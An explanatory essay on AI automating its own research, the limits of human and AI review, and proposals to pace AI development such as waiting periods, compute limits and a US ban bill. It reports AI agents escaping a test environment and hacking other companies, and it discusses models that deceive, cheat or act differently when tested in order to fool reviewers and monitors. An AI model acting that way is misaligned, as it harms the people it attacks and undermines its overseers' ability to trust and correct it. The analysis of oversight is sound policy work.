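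Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the real choice in similar terms. The dilemma disappears if a company's own losses from a failure are large enough. In the example, a liability rule that raised the company's loss from its own extra risk from 2 to more than 3 would make full review the better choice. Failures can already harm the company responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a company may underestimate such losses before a failure happens.

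### Code review at Anthropic

The code-review bottleneck at Anthropic is a mild form of this problem. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff also had far more new ideas and projects than they could pursue. The company has partly adopted the second response by using an automated reviewer based on Claude, which checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase.

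To test the reviewer, Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website, and found that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of them in time. Engineers had already missed these bugs, so the result shows what AI can add to the checks the company had. In the example, an AI reviewer that caught a third of the faults people missed would lower the number missed each year from 2.5 to about 1.6 and lengthen each cycle by only half a day.

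The test is much weaker evidence that AI could replace human reviewers, because it doesn't show how many bugs the AI would have missed that people caught. It also leaves out false alarms, which use up reviewers' time. The bugs were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, and a reviewer that is good at finding those might still miss a model's attempt to hide what it is doing.

A company can also keep people in the process without keeping much oversight. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that there are no clear criteria for meaningful human approval of AI research. An engineer who approves a thousand changes after reading a one-page summary may know little about what they do. The paper therefore recommends that developers thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work.

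Review can also come too late. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now arise during development. A company that reviews a model only before its public release may already have used it for months to write code and run experiments. People could monitor the model during this work, but Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), a study from the same institute, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

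### More papers than people can understand

Theoretical computer science shows what happens when the effort of producing research falls faster than the effort of judging it. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 meetings. The public list of *STOC 2027 Submissions* has 1,665. If each paper had one reader, each of the 99 programme committee members would read about 17 papers, compared with about eight for 800 submissions.

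In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. It worried about the number and quality of submissions, and also about talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own results. It therefore adopted several experimental rules:

- Each author can submit at most five papers.
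- Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- An author must record a video that explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers can use AI, but they should disclose how, and reviewers should still judge the work themselves.

The video has to last about 20 to 30 minutes and show a human author presenting. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits. The video requirement makes authors spend time on each paper, which gives them a reason not to submit work they don't understand. It saves reviewers time only if they don't have to watch every video. All 1,665 videos would run for about 700 hours, or seven hours per committee member.

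Submissions doubled despite the new rules. Nobody knows how many there would have been without them, but the increase may have been larger. STOC's committee reports that submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tripled in a year, from 20,000 to 60,000.

Other researchers propose different remedies. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed accounts of how authors used AI. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to make reviewing both faster and better. AI reviewers could help a lot with correctness, since a computer can check a formal proof line by line. They would help less with the committee's concern about authors' understanding, because a proof can be correct even if nobody at the conference can explain why it works or what to do next.

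The difference also matters in AI research, where a new training method can pass every test even though no engineer knows why it works. Engineers who don't understand a method will find it harder to predict when it will fail. STOC loses little by rejecting work that people can't explain, but an AI company that rejects a useful method for that reason may fall behind a rival that doesn't wait for an explanation.

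### Can AI invent its own oversight?

Oversight tools are complements to AI, and AI can help invent them, as the Claude agents did in their project on supervising a stronger model. If oversight tools improved as fast as the rest of AI research, review would never become a weak link. In the first example, if review also became 20 times as fast, it would take half a day and still fill only 10% of the cycle.

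People would then have to decide whether to trust the tools. Serious faults are rare, so it takes many tests to show that a reviewer almost never misses them. If an AI reviewer is tested on 3,000 known faults and catches them all, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 faults of the same kind. Developers would have to plant most of those faults themselves, and these might be easier to find than real ones.

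Adding a second AI reviewer may not help much. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% get past both, but two copies of one model may miss the same 10%. Reviewers from different companies might have fewer missed faults in common, although the companies would then have to show one another their most valuable research.

The system under review might also behave differently once the test is over. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* says that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not yet whether it will keep doing so when it matters. This is harder than finding bugs in an ordinary program, because an AI might change its behavior to pass the test.

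Even so, AI review could save people a lot of time if they only had to check the reviewer occasionally. Suppose people need 30 days to test an AI reviewer. If the result stays valid for 20 cycles, testing takes an average of 1.5 days per cycle, compared with ten days for full human review. But if each new model can fool the old reviewer in new ways, people have to repeat the 30-day test every cycle, which takes longer than reviewing the model themselves. AI can therefore relieve the bottleneck only if a reviewer tested on one model stays reliable on later models.

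### Why harm can arrive before the benefits

Jones's warning that weak links may speed up the risks of AI applies to any system with several essential parts. Suppose a payment system has ten such parts and each works on 99% of days, so the whole system works on about 90% of days. Making one part perfect raises this to only 91%, but an attack that stops one part on half of all days lowers it to 46%. Jones also names a virology laboratory as a possible target.

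Harmful uses may also need fewer complements than useful ones. A hospital has to test a new AI system, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's existing computers without anyone's approval.

Defenders have access to the same AI, but some of their work is slower. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, its effort to secure important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. The bottleneck in defence then moved from finding flaws to fixing them, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

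This difference affects how much society gains when a company shortens its review. If an AI product takes 300 days to reach most of its users after development, cutting eight days of review gets the benefits to them only about 2.5% sooner, yet some faults can do harm as soon as the company starts using the model internally. The case for careful review is weaker for improvements that reach users immediately, such as a better chatbot. But a company in a race has the same reason to cut review in both cases.

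### The request for a way to slow down

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

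The statement by itself therefore changes no term in the growth models, but the tools its signers request could later change several, such as the computing power available for research, the share of research tasks that AI does, or the minimum time between one model and the next. The signers don't agree on which tools to build. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes one OpenAI researcher who hopes the resulting institutions won't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response.

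Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, criticises the statement for the opposite reason. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that security measures will be useless once self-improvement begins in earnest. Soares also doubts that oversight will solve the problem. If he is right, a review would fail whether it took ten days or 100, and only stopping would help.

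In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that an extra year or two of studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk from AI. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these behaviours directly. This is a good argument for spending the extra time on safety research, but nobody has measured how much a year of that research lowers the risk.

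People also disagree about who should decide the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. A slowdown could protect its lead. But in September, the signers of a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) urged AI companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, because they expected governments to act too slowly. They wanted outsiders to be able to verify the framework and did not see it as a replacement for laws. Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, so even a voluntary agreement could need government support.

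### A pause that others can verify

In June, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. The company expected to slow or pause if other leading developers did too and everyone could verify it. In the idea production function, a complete pause sets frontier research effort R to zero, so the level of AI technology A stops rising.

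A pause leaves λ and β unchanged, so progress could accelerate again as soon as the pause ends. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a one-year pause, and companies gave research the same share of them, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would resume about 1.7 times as fast as before. The benefit of a pause depends on whether people use the time to improve oversight and whether the agreement also covers new chips.

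Verification is the main practical obstacle to a pause. Anthropic acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that their inputs also have ordinary uses. A company or country that kept training in secret could take the lead. The parties would also need to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as evidence that verification can work, but such arrangements took decades to build. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* calls the proposal short on specifics, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that the company understates how hard the technology will be to control.

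A company could pause alone without any verification, but Anthropic thinks this would mostly change which company leads. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, cites experts who similarly say that a company slowing down alone would risk losing ground to less careful rivals. Many also fear that a pause would give China an advantage. This objection is stronger against a pause by one company or country than against one that includes China, but a pause that includes China is much harder to arrange.

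By November, Amodei was more sceptical about a pause than his company had been in June. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects AI to bring great benefits, especially in medicine. He instead wants a law that limits the speed of progress.

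### Waiting periods

A speed limit can set a minimum length for each round of improvement. Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days. The table applies these waits to the 100-day example after AI has made all the other work 20 times as fast. It assumes that the ten-day review happens during the wait and that the other work can't start until the newest model is available.

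| Waiting period | Length of cycle | Overall gain compared with the original 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 days | 6.9 times |
| 14 days | 18.5 days | 5.4 times |
| 60 days | 64.5 days | 1.6 times |
| 90 days | 94.5 days | 1.1 times |

With a 14-day wait, cutting review from ten days to two no longer saves any time. A waiting period that applied to every company would therefore remove much of the competitive pressure to skip review. It would also set a minimum generation time of the kind Ord describes, which rules out explosive growth but not very fast growth.

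A real wait would slow research less than the table suggests, because the company could keep using its older models. Outsiders would also have to check what staff and AI agents do with the new model. Safety research and capability research often use the same code, so a company could easily label one as the other.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He imagines six more generations of Claude following once self-improvement takes off, in which case the waits would add only 84 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The company has also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, which postpones that model but doesn't change the later growth rate.

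### Reporting and limits on computing

Reporting rules help outsiders estimate the share of research tasks that AI does, f, and how much each improvement speeds up the next, though they don't directly change the speed of research. Outsiders could use these estimates to tell when a feedback loop is getting close to sustaining itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that have published safety policies, and such policies set thresholds for abilities that include automated AI research. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wants companies to disclose more about how they train their models and use them internally, and how fast they are progressing.

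Such reports are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. For example, outsiders can't check most of METR's assessment of Anthropic because the company kept much of the evidence confidential. Companies have a legitimate reason to protect their methods, since a rival that learned them could speed up too. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with access much like an employee's, as some bank supervisors already have. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. These evaluators could see confidential evidence without publishing it, though they can't inspect a secret project elsewhere.

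Reports also go out of date. If the pace of progress doubled every six months, it would rise by about 40% between quarterly reports. Evaluators who work inside the company all the time could notice this sooner, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

Limits on computing power directly reduce research effort R. In Greenblatt's formula, halving the computing power for experiments while research labour stays the same cuts the pace of software progress by 27%. If AI does all the labour on the same stock of chips, halving the chips also halves the labour, and the pace falls by 50%. A limit on computing power would therefore become more effective as AI took over more of the research.

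A fixed limit on computing power would gradually weaken as software became more efficient. If AI systems became 2.5 times as efficient each year, they would make up for a tenfold cut in computing power in about two and a half years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and enforcing it would get harder as smaller groups of chips became enough to do the same work. The same chips are also used to answer users' questions and for medical research. A limit on all AI computing would sacrifice some of those benefits, while a limit on AI research alone would require someone to check what each chip is being used for. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* recommends that companies detect AI agents misusing computing power, which would help them enforce a research limit on their own systems.

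### The proposed US ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most restrictive proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

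The bill would also prohibit a list of "precursor" abilities, which is the most important part for the growth models. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Banning it would force f, the share of research tasks that AI does, down towards zero. In Davidson and colleagues' case where AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, taking AI out of software research would lower the total for the feedback loops from 1.33 to 0.33. Growth would no longer be explosive, though AI could still help to design chips and make other products.

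The bill goes further than that calculation because it would ban systems capable of AI research, even if nobody uses them for it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors say current models can automate research to build smarter AI. The bill would therefore seem to outlaw products people already use. It mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, and its criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

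It is hard to remove a model's ability to do AI research without losing other abilities, because a model that can write and test software for a bank can also do so for training AI. A ban on using AI for AI research would preserve more of the benefits, but investigators would have to distinguish that research from ordinary programming inside each company. In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement for the next Congress. He thought some Republicans might support it.

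A US ban would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. Sanders and Casar want the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Those agreements would face the same verification problems as a pause. They would also have to last much longer, and the reward for breaking them would grow as chips became cheaper and published research made advanced AI easier to build.
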